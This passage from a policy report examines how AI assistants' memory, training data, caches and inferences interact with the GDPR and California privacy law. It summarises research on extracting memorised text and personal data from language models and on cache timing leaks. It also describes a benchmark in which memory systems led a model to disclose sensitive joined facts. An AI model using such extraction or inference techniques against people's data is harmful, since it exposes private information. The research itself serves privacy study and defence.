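Character.AI's excluded chats also show that erasing everything quickly isn't always kinder. The company faces allegations that its chatbots encouraged minors to discuss self-harm and sex. Erasing the children's chats would keep them from the company's future owners and from intruders, but it would also destroy much of the evidence of what the chatbots said. A company whose product may have done harm therefore has reasons other than privacy to prefer short retention periods.

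A simple calculation helps with choosing a period. Suppose that half of all serious problems come to light within 60 days, half of the remainder in the next 60 days, and so on. If a company keeps every chat for *T* days, the share of problems whose records still exist when someone starts looking is

1 − 2^(−*T*/60).

The number of chats in storage at any time grows in proportion to *T*.

| Retention period | Problems with records still available | Chats in storage, relative to 30 days |
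|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 29% | 1 |
| 180 days | 87.5% | 6 |
| 360 days | 98% | 12 |

In these invented figures, keeping chats for six months instead of 30 days triples the share of problems that someone can investigate. Keeping them for another six months adds about eleven percentage points and doubles the number of stored chats. Nearly all of the extra chats would belong to people like Ana, whose question about a hay fever tablet would be of no use to an investigator but could be useful to a thief or a buyer.

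Separating the stored chats from the model reduces the conflict but does not remove it. OpenAI's arrangement in 2025 shows that a company can hold chats for a court while keeping them out of its assistant's answers. That would deal with unwanted personalisation and training, but only erasure protects the chats from a data breach, a further court order or a bankruptcy sale. Safety checks that use earlier sessions also need ongoing access to the log. A company could give the checking software access to recent sessions and deny it to the part of the system that writes recipes and cover letters.

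California's law on children's chatbots may be a better model for long retention periods, because its three-year minimum covers only conversations connected with serious harm or the risk of it. Combined with a fairly short default, this would keep most of the useful evidence while storing far less about Ana's life. But the company must notice the harm before the default period ends. If it erases its copy of the chats after one month and a parent discovers them after eight, the company will have no copy to preserve. The right default therefore depends on how long such harms take to surface, and a regulator could require companies to report those delays before it sets the period.

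## Do model weights, caches and long conversations count?

An inspector can open a saved note, a profile or a log and look for Ana's epilepsy, but a model's weights are billions of numbers with no entry for Ana. A prompt cache holds intermediate results of the model's computation, and a conversation that has been running since March may not use any memory feature. Weights, caches and long conversations could each make something Ana said on Monday available on Friday, or appear to, so a legal definition of memory has to deal with all three.

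### How much text a model has memorised

Earlier we tested a saved note by running Friday's request with and without it. To test weights the same way, a developer would have to retrain the model from scratch without Ana's chat. Researchers use less computation by checking whether a model reproduces text from its training data more readily than similar text that was not in that data.

A model has memorised a passage if its weights encode the passage in some form. Extraction means getting the model to output the passage. Cooper (2026) writes in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* that a long enough match between the output and the passage is overwhelming evidence of memorisation, but that some memorised text never comes out. The usual test gives the model the first 50 tokens (words or pieces of words, roughly 37 words in total) of a 100-token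 passage and checks whether it continues with the other 50 exactly.

The model produces one token at a time, so its chance of producing the whole continuation is the product of its chances of getting each token right:

*p* = *q₁* × *q₂* × … × *q₅₀*

If every token has a 99% chance, the continuation has a 61% chance. At 90% per token, that falls to 0.5%.

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested OLMo 2, a model whose training data are public, on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from those data and 5,000 from articles dated after training ended. The model reproduced ten tokens from 7.54% of the passages it had seen and 1.84% of those it had not, so about a quarter of the apparent memorisation was good guessing. With 50 tokens, the rates fell to 0.74% (37 passages) and 0.04%. The 0.04% came from a single match with text that had been in the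 training data after all.

The claim that fine-tuned models can reproduce 85% to 90% of a copyrighted book, which has reached lawyers, is flawed because it counts text a model could produce by guessing. Fine-tuning means further training of a finished model on a smaller collection. Cooper points out that the figure counts any run of five matching words, such as "two cups on the table", across 100 attempts at each excerpt. Cooper accepts the longest matches in the same experiments, which run to hundreds of words, as real extraction.

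The amount also varies greatly from one text to another. Cooper and colleagues compared books in the training data of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B with newer books by the same authors. By that standard the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*. But someone who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to get only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* word for word. The chance of seeing a passage at least once in *n* attempts is

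1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ,

and for the least likely passages that still counted as memorised, *p* was about 10⁻²¹. At a thousand attempts per second, a researcher would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing one. Commercial models show the same unevenness: Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, recovered almost all of two copyrighted books from one 2025 model, but 10% or less in most of their experiments.

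These tests are designed to draw out training text. In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) also gave three open models ordinary sentences as prompts. At most 0.03% of the answers were complete copies of 50 tokens or more, compared with 0.14% to 0.52% when the prompt was the opening of a training document. With no prompt, the models often copied as much as they did when given a document's opening, but most of the copied text was software licences, code and templates.

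A model can sometimes complete personal data by using clues in the prompt. Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, gave models the text just before an email address or phone number in their training data, in 32 languages. The largest model completed 1.08% of the email addresses and 0.23% of the phone numbers. Most successes came from prompts containing a strong clue, such as the name used to build the address, or a fax number one or two digits away from the phone number. With few clues, the rate fell to almost zero. The models were small and old, and larger ones tend to memorise more.

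Together, these results make it unlikely that a stranger could get Ana's question out of a model trained on her chat. They don't rule it out, since a passage that fails such a test may still be in the weights.

### Hamburg and the European Board

Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concluded in its July 2024 discussion paper, *Large Language Models and Personal Data*, that the weights of a language model contain no personal data. A model breaks text into fragments, so the name Mia Müller becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and training adjusts how likely one fragment is to follow another. The EU's highest court has treated IP addresses and vehicle identification numbers as personal data because they point to a person, and Hamburg argues that a fragment like "ller" does not.

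This part of the argument would apply equally to a text file. Its letters also occur in many other words, but anyone who opens the file can still read about Mia Müller, because the information is in the arrangement of the letters. Hamburg's argument about effort is better. EU law considers only the means of identification that someone is reasonably likely to use, and Hamburg thinks that extraction takes too much expertise, time and access to the original training data, and may be illegal. It knew that researchers had spent only $200 on 25 million queries, but replied that this figure left out the labour and the checking.

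Five months later the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, took a different view. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), information from the training data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters. A model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that anyone will extract that data directly or obtain it through queries, whether on purpose or by accident. National authorities have to assess each model individually.

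The Board doesn't put a number on "insignificant", but it applies the standard to every individual whose data went into training. An average such as 0.74% therefore cannot show that the standard is met, because the likelihood may not be insignificant for the people whose details are in the 0.74%. A developer also cannot rely on a list of failed attacks, since the Board accepts these only as evidence about those particular attacks. If the developer's documents don't show that its anonymisation measures worked, the authority can find a breach of the duty to demonstrate compliance.

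The Board also wants authorities to consider people with direct access to the model. Someone who has the weights can compute *p* for any sentence without waiting for the model to produce it, so they can compare the values for "Ana Ruiz has epilepsy" and "Ana Ruiz has asthma". Sentences that short would give many false alarms, for the reasons above, but a long passage that nobody could extract by asking might still be recognisable this way.

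| Question | Hamburg | EDPB |
|---|---|---|
| Do the weights contain personal data? | No | Sometimes |
| Does data protection law cover storing the model? | No | Yes, unless the model is anonymous |
| Does it cover what people type and what the model answers? | Yes, where these contain personal data | Yes, where these contain personal data |
| May an organisation use a model that another company trained unlawfully? | Yes | It must first assess how the company trained it, unless the model is anonymous |

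The last row may matter most in practice. Under the Board's approach, a city that buys a model for its permit office must check how the developer got its training data. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* predicts that such checks will take considerable effort.

### The German consultation

Germany's federal data protection commissioner opened a public consultation on memorised data on 10 July 2025. The announcement (BfDI, 2025) starts from the premise that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data. According to Roccia's *A view from Brussels*, one question was whether the calculation that follows a prompt counts as processing of personal data even when the answer contains none.

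Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), who work for the commissioner, presented the results in January in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*. They evaluated 30 submissions, more than half of them from business. Two thirds favoured judging each model by its risk. One sixth (five submissions) considered language models always anonymous, and another sixth considered them never anonymous. These are the respondents' opinions and are not binding.

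The answers on deletion are more useful. About three quarters of the responses favoured measures around the model, such as filters that stop it from giving out personal data. Bortnikov and Gosten report that this was described as fighting symptoms, but also that there is no practical alternative. Data can hardly be deleted reliably from the weights, and training a new model without it costs too much to do for each request. A filter can also create a new record of the information someone wanted removed. To stop a model from mentioning Ana's epilepsy, for example, a company may have to keep her name and condition on a list.

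### California's AB 1008 and the "not databases" argument

California addressed part of the question in AB 1008, which has been in force since January 2025. The law amended the state's consumer privacy act to clarify that personal information can exist in "abstract digital formats", including AI systems "capable of outputting personal information". A company can therefore no longer refuse a request to delete data from an AI system solely on the grounds that the data are in the wrong format.

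The phrase "capable of outputting" doesn't specify how likely the output must be. A model that would produce Ana's sentence once in 10²¹ attempts is capable of it in theory, so a court would have to choose a sensible limit. The wording also refers to AI systems, so it covers an assistant that finds Ana's details in a database, whatever its weights contain. California's act excludes much publicly available information, including a good deal of what developers collect from the web.

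Industry bodies and some lawyers reject the comparison with storage. Bitkom (2025), the German digital industry association, told the federal commissioner that models are not databases. *LLMs Are Not Databases*, from the American think tank ICLE, argues that weights encode probabilities and contain no rows that someone could look up. It says that copying is rare and mostly affects text that appears many times in the training data, so a private person's one-off remark is unlikely to come out. It concludes that the law should concentrate on what a model puts out, because US federal privacy law generally attaches liability to using or disclosing information.

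Much of this fits the measurements, and the point about databases is right as a description. But a thing can contain information without being a database, as a photograph does. One of ICLE's figures is also misleading. It gives the rate of copying as about 0.1%, citing a study in which Nicholas Carlini and colleagues generated more than 600,000 texts and confirmed 604 copied passages. The researchers checked only 1,800 of those texts, chosen as likely copies, and found that about a third were, so the number of copies among the rest is unknown.

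In November 2025, two courts reached different answers to a similar question in copyright cases. In GEMA's case against OpenAI, a Munich court held that song lyrics memorised in the model were copies, a ruling that was under appeal when Ahmed and colleagues described it in January 2026. In Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the High Court in London decided that an image model was not an infringing copy because it did not store the pictures used to train it. The laws, models and evidence differed, so the rulings can both be right about the models at issue. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) rejects broad generalisations even about all of a single model's training data.

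When every user gets the same model weights, those weights are a poor reason to classify a chatbot as one that remembers its users. They may still contain personal data about a particular person, such as Ana.

### A model trained for one person

Fine-tuning can also adapt a model to a single user. Suppose one block of the model's weights is a grid Θ of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers, nearly 16.8 million in all. Copying and retraining all such blocks for each customer would be expensive. A common technique called LoRA leaves Θ alone and trains two thin grids, *B* (4,096 by 8) and *A* (8 by 4,096), whose product it adds:

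Θ′ = Θ + *BA*

The two thin grids have 65,536 numbers between them, 256 times fewer than Θ. A company could train them on Ana's chats, store them under her account and load them whenever she opens the assistant.

Under a functional definition this is plainly memory, because Ana's earlier words change later answers even though no text about her enters the input. The company can repeat the comparison from the first section by running Friday's request with and without her file. Deletion is easy, since the company erases the file and the chats it came from. Correction is much harder, because nobody can change "epilepsy" to "migraine" in 65,536 numbers. Ana would also learn nothing from seeing the numbers.

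The EDPB gives the example of a model fine-tuned on recordings of one person to imitate their voice, which it says cannot be anonymous. An assistant trained to recall details about Ana would not be anonymous either. It is also hard to predict which details a model will memorise during fine-tuning. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) found that how often a personal detail appeared in the training data was a poor predictor of whether the model would memorise it. A company therefore couldn't assume that the model had not memorised a detail Ana mentioned only once.

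Some products have worked this way. In 2022 the app Lensa trained a separate copy of an image model on each customer's selfies to produce portraits. Developers have also fine-tuned large language models on their own data through services from OpenAI, Google and Thinking Machines. But in 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google still describe memory features that save text, with no separate weights for each user. Text takes less computation to update than weights, and the user can read it. These companies could adopt per-user weights later, and smaller companies may already use them without advertising it.

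### Models that change while in use

Some research models do change their own weights as they read. In Titans, a design that Ali Behrouz and colleagues at Google published around the start of 2025, part of the model is a small network whose weights *m* the system adjusts during use. Leaving out some details, each step is

*m′* = (1 − α)*m* − η*g*.

Here *g* measures how the network's error on the new text would change with each weight, so surprising text causes a larger adjustment. The number η sets the step size, and α sets how quickly older material fades.

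Whether this is memory in the legal sense depends on what the operator does at the end of the session. If the operator discards *m′*, the network has served only as a context window. If the operator saves *m′* for Ana and loads it on Friday, *m′* is a memory store made of weights, with the same problems of access and correction as her fine-tuned file. If everyone shared one *m′*, Ana's words could affect strangers' answers within minutes.

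No major assistant is publicly documented as doing this in 2026. The closest commercial practice is frequent retraining. In September 2025, the company behind the code editor Cursor said it updated its autocomplete model several times a day, using records of which suggestions programmers had accepted or rejected. Very little information passes from one user to another this way, and each update changes the model for everyone. But frequent retraining cuts the time between logged activity and new weights from months to hours, so a definition that excludes training because it is slow would become outdated.

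### Prompt caches

Ana's fiftieth question in a long chat may add only 20 words to the almost 15,000 that the application sends again. For each token, the model computes numbers that it reuses when processing later tokens. These numbers depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if a new input begins with exactly the same text as a recent one, the numbers for that part are the same. The provider can save them in a prompt cache and compute only those for the last 20 words.

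An ordinary prompt cache saves time and money. The software computes it from text that is already in the current input, so the model's answer is the same with or without it, apart from tiny rounding differences and the usual randomness. If Ana opens a new chat on Friday that doesn't contain Monday's conversation, the two inputs begin differently and the software can't use the old cache. A functional definition of memory therefore excludes an ordinary prompt cache.

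The cache is still a record derived from what Ana typed, and data protection law can cover it while it exists. It usually doesn't last long. In late 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic offered cache lifetimes between about five minutes and 24 hours. Caches can also leak a small amount of information if a provider shares them between customers, because someone who sends the same text as Ana gets a faster reply and learns that somebody sent it recently. Chenchen Gu and colleagues at Stanford found signs of such sharing at seven providers in 2025.

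Two features with similar names carry information forward. Google has let developers save a long text as a named cache and refer to it in later requests without sending it again. If the text is Ana's chat history and the application uses it in a new session, the cache is a memory store. In semantic caching, an application saves whole answers and reuses them when a new question is similar enough. A stranger who asks about epilepsy medicine and hay fever tablets might then receive the answer written for Ana, including any personal details it repeats. A regulator who exempted "caches" by name would exempt both features.

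### One conversation that lasts for months

A rule that applies only between sessions gives companies a reason to run fewer, longer sessions. Several current models accept about a million tokens of input, or roughly 740,000 words. If Ana and a companion chatbot exchange 2,000 words a day in one thread, a year of conversation fits into the model's input without any summary, note or search. Once the thread exceeds that limit and the application summarises the older parts, it writes and reads stored notes just as a memory feature does, although Ana still sees one conversation.

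Suppose a user talks to a chatbot from 21:00 to 22:00 every evening for 90 days, always in the same thread. The number of sessions she has had depends on the definition of a session.

| A new session begins | Sessions after 90 days |
|---|---|
| When the user opens a new thread | 1 |
| After 24 hours without a message | 1 |
| After 12 hours without a message | 90 |
| After 30 minutes without a message | 90, plus one for every long break |

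The 24-hour limit in the second row never applies to someone who returns every evening, even though it sounds strict. A limit on the age of the information, like New York's twelve-hour rule for minors, applies however often the person returns. It also has drawbacks. An adult who spends three weeks on a job application in one thread expects the assistant to know what was in the first draft, which she can still see by scrolling up.

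That visibility is a fair reason to treat a long thread more leniently than a hidden profile, since Ana can read everything the assistant might draw on and can start afresh in a new chat. The reason is weaker once the application replaces old messages with a summary she can't see. It is also weaker for companion chatbots. Someone attached to a character may be unwilling to abandon the only thread that holds their history together, and the worry behind those laws is intimacy that builds up over months, which can happen in a single thread.

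Ana can also copy Monday's conversation into Friday's chat herself. The epilepsy remark is then part of *x*, her own input, and the system has not remembered it. A rule that treated this as memory would forbid people to repeat themselves. If the assistant later saves the pasted text, that saved copy counts as memory.

Companies could exploit this exception too. An app might end each chat by offering Ana a block of text and suggesting that she paste it into the next one. As long as she can read it, edit it and leave it out, she has more control than most memory features give her. If the app keeps the block on her phone and adds it to each new chat automatically, the software is carrying the text between chats. An inspector can tell the two apart by opening a new chat, pasting nothing and looking at what reaches the model.

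## What rights do people have over facts a system infers about them?

Ana told her AI assistant that she takes medicine for epilepsy, and the assistant inferred that she "may be unfit to drive." Her rights over that inference under the GDPR depend first on whether a conclusion about a person is personal data, and then on the wording of each right, because one of them covers only data she supplied.

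### Opinions about a person

Peter Nowak, a trainee accountant in Ireland, failed a professional examination and asked for his answers and the examiner's comments. The examining body refused because it did not regard them as personal data. In *Peter Nowak v Data Protection Commissioner* (2017), the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled that they were. The CJEU's press release explains that the phrase "any information" in the legal definition of personal data includes opinions and assessments as well as objective facts. Information relates to a person if its content, purpose or effect links it to them. The guess about Ana is linked to her in all three ways because it describes her, the software keeps it to tailor its answers to her, and it could put her off a job.

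Three years earlier, in YS (C-141/12), the same court had limited what counts as personal data. Applicants for Dutch residence permits wanted to see the internal document in which an official had assessed their case. According to Mondaq's *Court of Justice rules on the definition of personal data*, the court held that the facts about them in that document were personal data but the legal analysis was not. It reasoned that the right of access lets people check information about themselves and have errors corrected, and an applicant cannot check a legal analysis in that way. Korff (2014) contrasted the ruling with the broader test that European regulators had been using, under which even data about an object, such as a phone's location, can relate to the person closely associated with it.

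Suppose the city's permit agent writes, "Ruiz has epilepsy. Rule 4 requires a certificate less than a year old. Hers is older, so the application fails." Her condition and the age of her certificate are personal data. The step that applies Rule 4 resembles the Dutch official's analysis, and the city could try to withhold it. But the statement "may be unfit to drive" describes her health and abilities, and a letter from her doctor could show that it is wrong, so a company could not withhold it from her by labelling it "analysis".

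### Health facts that nobody typed

EU law prohibits processing special-category data, including health data, unless an exception applies. For a consumer assistant, the realistic exception is explicit consent, because a contract with the user does not qualify as one.

The prohibition also covers sensitive facts that can be inferred. A Lithuanian anti-corruption law required heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published the declarations online. The forms did not ask about sexual orientation, but a reader could often deduce it from the name of a spouse or partner. In OT (C-184/20), the CJEU held in August 2022 that publishing those names was processing special-category data. In October 2024, in Lindenapotheke (C-21/23), it treated online orders for pharmacy-only medicines as health data even when no prescription was needed, as long as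 there was some probability that the medicine was for the customer. An online order for Ana's hay fever tablet could therefore be health data, regardless of the epilepsy.

On its own, "may be unfit to drive" could refer to a lost licence, but next to the note about epilepsy medicine, it reveals something about the user's health. The company needs a valid exception for the guess as well as for the note. A user who agrees to let an assistant save health topics she mentions has probably not explicitly agreed to let it draw medical conclusions.

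It is unclear how far OT extends. The CJEU's cases involved one short step from a name or a medicine to a sensitive fact, and the court set no limit on how long a chain of deductions may be. An assistant that knows Ana's bus route, her dinner requests and when she is away from work could deduce a good deal about her health. If every such item counts as health data, so does nearly everything in a memory store. Daniel Solove, an American privacy scholar, made this argument in *Data Is What Data Does* (2024) and proposed regulating harm and risk instead of categories of data.

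Purpose limitation is a separate constraint, but it allows an organisation to reuse data in ways compatible with the original purpose. To judge compatibility, the organisation must consider the link between the two purposes, the context of collection, the sensitivity of the data, the consequences for the person and any safeguards. The city would struggle to justify using a medical certificate from Ana's parking application when she later applies to drive a city van, because the certificate contains health data and she could be turned down for the job.

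The case of an assistant that saves information for "personalisation" is less clear-cut, because almost any later use fits that purpose. In 2013 the EU's data protection authorities gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague. In October 2024 the CJEU held, in a case against Meta (C-446/21), that a social network may not combine all the personal data it holds for targeted advertising without limits on time or type of data. That ruling concerned advertising, so a company that planned to use years of Ana's chats to choose advertisements would have to take it seriously.

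### Five rights, two records

If both records are in Ana's store, the GDPR treats them as follows.

| Right | "Takes medicine for epilepsy" | "May be unfit to drive" |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Yes | Yes, with enough context to understand it |
| Correction | Yes, if it is wrong | Yes, though the company may argue about what "wrong" means |
| Erasure | Yes, usually after she withdraws consent | Yes, but deleting the note may leave the guess in place |
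| Objection | Depends on the company's legal basis | Depends on the company's legal basis |
| Portability | Yes, if the company relies on consent or a contract | No |

**Access.** Ana can ask for a copy of her data, including data the company produced itself. The CJEU (2023) considered what the copy must contain in a case about the credit agency CRIF. The law firm Wiggin explains that the copy must reproduce the data fully and faithfully, and that a company that generated the data from other data may also have to supply the context needed to understand them. A bare "may be unfit to drive" would probably not be enough if Ana could not tell where it came from. A memory summary page that leaves out details the assistant can still use would probably not be enough either.

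The company also has a duty to inform Ana without being asked. EU law requires organisations to tell people about data they did not collect from them directly, and DataGuidance, a legal information service, reports a CJEU ruling that this includes data "generated by the controller itself". There are exceptions, such as when informing people would take disproportionate effort, but a company that already communicates with Ana through an app would find that hard to argue.

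People normally don't have to give a reason for an access request. In 2023 the CJEU held that a patient could have a free first copy of his dental records, even though he wanted them in order to sue. But in March 2026 the court ruled that a company may refuse a request made solely to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR, according to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of 'abusive' request for access*.

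Nowak, an exam candidate, could see his answers but could not use data protection law to correct the wrong ones. Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, Judgment of 20 December 2017, C-434/16, Nowak* describes this as a limit on correcting data tied to a particular time. An exam script is accurate if it shows what the candidate wrote that day. It would be inaccurate if, for example, someone had mixed up two candidates' papers.

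Accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so that reasoning would not help a company that says its note accurately records what the software concluded. An exam script shows what a candidate knew on one day, but the assistant keeps its note to describe Ana now. If her doctor has cleared her to drive, the note is wrong for that purpose. The word "may" makes the dispute harder, since a hedged guess is almost never strictly false. Ana could then ask the company to add what is missing, such as "seizure-free for six years, holds a full licence", and to restrict its use of the guess while it checks.

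**Erasure.** Ana can have data erased if, for example, she withdraws the consent the company relied on, or the company processed the data unlawfully. Unlawful processing may be the stronger ground for erasing the guess, because the company may never have had valid consent to make it. But deleting only the guess achieves little, because the model can infer it again from the note.

The right to object applies only if the company's legal basis for using the data is legitimate interests or a public task. If Ana objects, the company must stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue, and it must always stop using the data for direct marketing. If the company relies on consent, she can withdraw it instead. A city that runs its permit scheme as a public task would have to consider her objection.

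The right to data portability lets people take data to another provider in a machine-readable format, but only data that they "provided". Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2017, this includes data an organisation observed, such as an activity log, but not data it inferred, such as the outcome of an assessment of a user's health. Ana can therefore transfer the information about her medicine, but not the system's guess about her driving.

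The distinction follows the wording of the law, and it lets a company refuse requests to hand the results of its own analysis to a competitor. Ana can still get the guess through the right of access and paste it into another assistant herself, though she may prefer to leave it behind.

### Explaining a decision

An inference does more harm when an organisation acts on it. In the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment rated her too risky. Dun & Bradstreet, which had produced the score, told her only that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data equally. According to the Austrian court, the information she received suggested that she was creditworthy.

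People have the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions. The CJEU held that someone affected by such a decision has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to their data. Neither a formula nor a list of every step would be enough, because most people could not understand them. It might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. If the company claims a trade secret, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the person's interest in the explanation against the company's interest in secrecy.

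Suppose the city's hiring software rejects Ana for the van job without human review. A useful explanation would be, "Without the certificate from your parking application, you would have had an interview." The city can check this by rerunning her job application without the certificate. It should be careful about asking the language model why it rejected her, because the model may give a plausible reason that had little to do with the result. The decision would also be hard to defend, because EU law allows fully automated decisions like this one to use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

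If Ana's own assistant advises her against applying, no one has made a decision about her in this sense, even if she takes the advice. In SCHUFA (C-634/21), the CJEU extended the rule to a credit score that someone else relies on heavily in deciding, but a chatbot's warning to the person herself is quite different from such a score.

### A right to reasonable inferences

Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt, of the University of Oxford, concluded in *A Right to Reasonable Inferences* (2019) that European law protects people poorly against inferences, relying partly on the court cases *YS* and *Nowak*. In their reading, people can get a copy of the data used to make an inference but have little power over the inference itself, even though it is usually what affects their lives.

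They proposed a new right for high-risk inferences, meaning those that invade privacy or damage someone's reputation and are hard to verify, yet feed into important decisions. The organisation would have to justify such an inference in advance by explaining:

- why these data are an acceptable basis for it
- why it is relevant and acceptable for the purpose or decision
- whether the data and the method are accurate and statistically reliable

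People could then challenge an inference they considered unreasonable. The guess about Ana would probably fail on reliability, because taking epilepsy medicine is weak evidence of whether a person is allowed to drive. She could contest it without having to disprove a statement that uses the word "may".

In *Opinions can be incorrect (in our opinion)!* (2020), Dara Hallinan and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius argued that the GDPR's accuracy principle already applies to opinions, and should. If they are right, Ana needs the existing law to be enforced more than she needs a new right. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment also provides part of what Wachter and Mittelstadt wanted, but only for automated decisions and only after the decision has been made.

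A right to have inferences justified in advance would also be hard to apply to AI assistants. A credit agency makes one type of inference about millions of people and can document its method once. An assistant makes many different inferences about each person, often in passing, and its developer could not justify each one beforehand. The developer could instead justify categories of inference, for example by ruling out conclusions about health, and test whether the system stays within them. Limiting the right to important decisions would also be difficult, because the assistant saves a guess about Ana before anyone knows whether it will influence a recipe or a job application.

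### California's rule on inferences

The California Consumer Privacy Act settles in its text the question that Nowak had to take to court. Its definition of personal information includes inferences drawn from other personal information to create a profile of a consumer's preferences, characteristics, behaviour, abilities and similar traits. "May be unfit to drive" is an inference about an ability, so the definition would cover it if it were drawn to create such a profile.

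In March 2022 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, issued an opinion that consumers have a right to see inferences a business generated internally. The right applies if the inference comes from the kinds of information listed in the state's privacy statute and the business uses it to create a profile. The source can even be public information that the law would not otherwise cover. Under the opinion, a business that works out a full postal code to deliver a parcel does not create a profile. A business may protect a trade secret, such as its algorithm, but it cannot withhold inferences just by asserting that they are secret.

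California's right to delete covers information the business collected "from the consumer", which excludes conclusions the business reached itself. The duty to supply data in a portable format has a similar limit. The right to correct is broader and covers any inaccurate information the business maintains about the person. If a business refuses to correct health information, the state's regulations let the consumer submit a statement of up to 250 words for the file. In California, Ana could therefore see the guess and dispute it, but the general right to delete would not clearly help her remove it. Under the GDPR, she could ask to see, correct and delete it.

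### Facts that no single session contains

The guesses discussed so far were stored as sentences. A system can also reach a sensitive conclusion by combining harmless records, as *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) showed with a benchmark called MemJoin.

An example close to theirs would go like this. In one session Ana asks her assistant to note an appointment on 14 March. In another she mentions the booking code, NX-7. Weeks later she pastes in a hospital leaflet that says NX codes are for the seizure clinic. When she asks for a message to her manager requesting the morning off, the draft says that she will be at the seizure clinic on 14 March. If *r* is that fact and *s*₁ to *s*₃ are the sessions, then

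*s*₁, *s*₂ and *s*₃ together imply *r*, but no single *sₖ* does.

A filter that checks each session for sensitive statements would find only a date, a code and a leaflet.

Yang and colleagues built 288 synthetic cases of this kind. In each, a person's link to a sensitive service, its site and a date could be recovered only by combining sessions. As a check, language models had to fail to find the link, both in each session alone and after a cross-reference between sessions was broken. Six memory systems then processed the sessions in order. The model Qwen3.5-9B was then told not to volunteer private facts and given an ordinary task that did not require the secret. They ran each case three times and counted it as a disclosure if at least two answers stated the person, service, site and date together.

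| Memory system | All three details reached the model | Cases disclosed, selected memories | Cases disclosed, whole store |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-Mem | 100% | 13.9% | 14.9% |
| MemGPT | 100% | 11.1% | 14.2% |
| Mem0 | 64.8% | 9.4% | 14.6% |
| SimpleMem | 81.5% | 9.4% | 17.7% |
| MemoryBank | 98.4% | 8.7% | 13.9% |
| LangMem | 60.2% | 5.9% | 6.6% |
| Full conversations, no memory system | 100% | 22.9% | |
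| No history | 0% | 0% | |

LangMem's low figure is partly due to lost details, because the service, site and date did not always reach the model. When they did, 13.8% of the model's answers disclosed the link, about the same as for A-Mem. Overall, the model disclosed links less often with memory systems than with the full conversations, but the memory systems also caused some new disclosures. In 15 of the 40 cases where the model disclosed the link using A-Mem, it had not done so when it read the original conversations, so A-Mem's rewriting and linking of notes can make a connection easier to state.

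The leaks also recur in the same cases. A-Mem disclosed the link in 14.4% of individual answers. If each answer had carried that chance independently, at least two of three answers would have leaked the link in about 5.6% of cases (3*p*² − 2*p*³ with *p* = 0.144), but the actual figure was 13.9%. For some combinations of records, A-Mem discloses the link consistently enough that asking again is unlikely to give a safer answer.

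Most of the fixes had drawbacks. A stronger privacy instruction cut disclosure from 11.1% to 5.9% in MemGPT but barely changed it in A-Mem. Masking personal details in the records eliminated disclosure in both systems but cut A-Mem's task completion rate from about 20% to 5%. Replacing the shared names and codes that linked records reduced disclosure even where every detail stayed visible (from 16.4% to 7.7% in A-Mem on matched cases), but it made answers less helpful on tasks that depended on content. A second model that checked each answer before release nearly eliminated disclosure without lowering the overall completion rate, but it had information about what the task allowed, which a real product might not have.

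These percentages do not estimate how often real assistants leak. Every case contained a secret by design, the people were invented, and language models judged the answers without a systematic human check. The counting rule, however, lowers the rates, because an answer that linked a person to a clinic without naming the date did not count as a full disclosure. Across seven answering models, disclosure rates with selected memories ranged from 0.7% to 20.1%, and every memory system produced some disclosures with every model.

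### When the conclusion exists only in the answer

In the clinic example, no record shows that Ana attends the seizure clinic until the model writes it. If she asked for her data the day before, a complete copy would include the date, the code and the leaflet, but not the inference. She would have nothing to correct, because every record is true. She could prevent the disclosure by deleting any session that supplies an essential link, but to identify one she would have to make the deduction she hoped nobody would make.

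The GDPR still applies to what the system does. Its definition of processing, which the CJEU (2023) quotes in the dental records case, includes retrieval, use and combination as well as storage, so joining the three records is itself processing. The company needs a legal basis for it, the use must fit the purpose for which the company collected the data, and under OT the rules on health data also apply. The rights of access, correction and erasure become useful once the system has answered, because the saved chat then contains the conclusion. By that time Ana may have sent the message to her manager, and deleting the chat would not change what the manager knows.

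OT might also apply before anyone draws the inference. If data are sensitive whenever a sensitive fact can be deduced from them, then the date, code and leaflet together are health data from the day the leaflet arrives. A company could hardly comply with that, because it would have to examine every combination of records for conclusions that no one has yet drawn. Yang and colleagues make a similar point about the moment a system writes a note, when the later records and tasks that would make the note sensitive do not yet exist. A duty to control what the system combines and states is easier to meet and to test.

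California's definition probably does not cover the case. The attorney general's opinion requires that an inference "create a profile", and one that appears only in a single message does not obviously do so. If the software then saves "attends seizure clinic" to Ana's profile, the definition applies. Any rule limited to stored records has the same gap, which grows as models become better at connecting facts.

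### Who can identify Ana?

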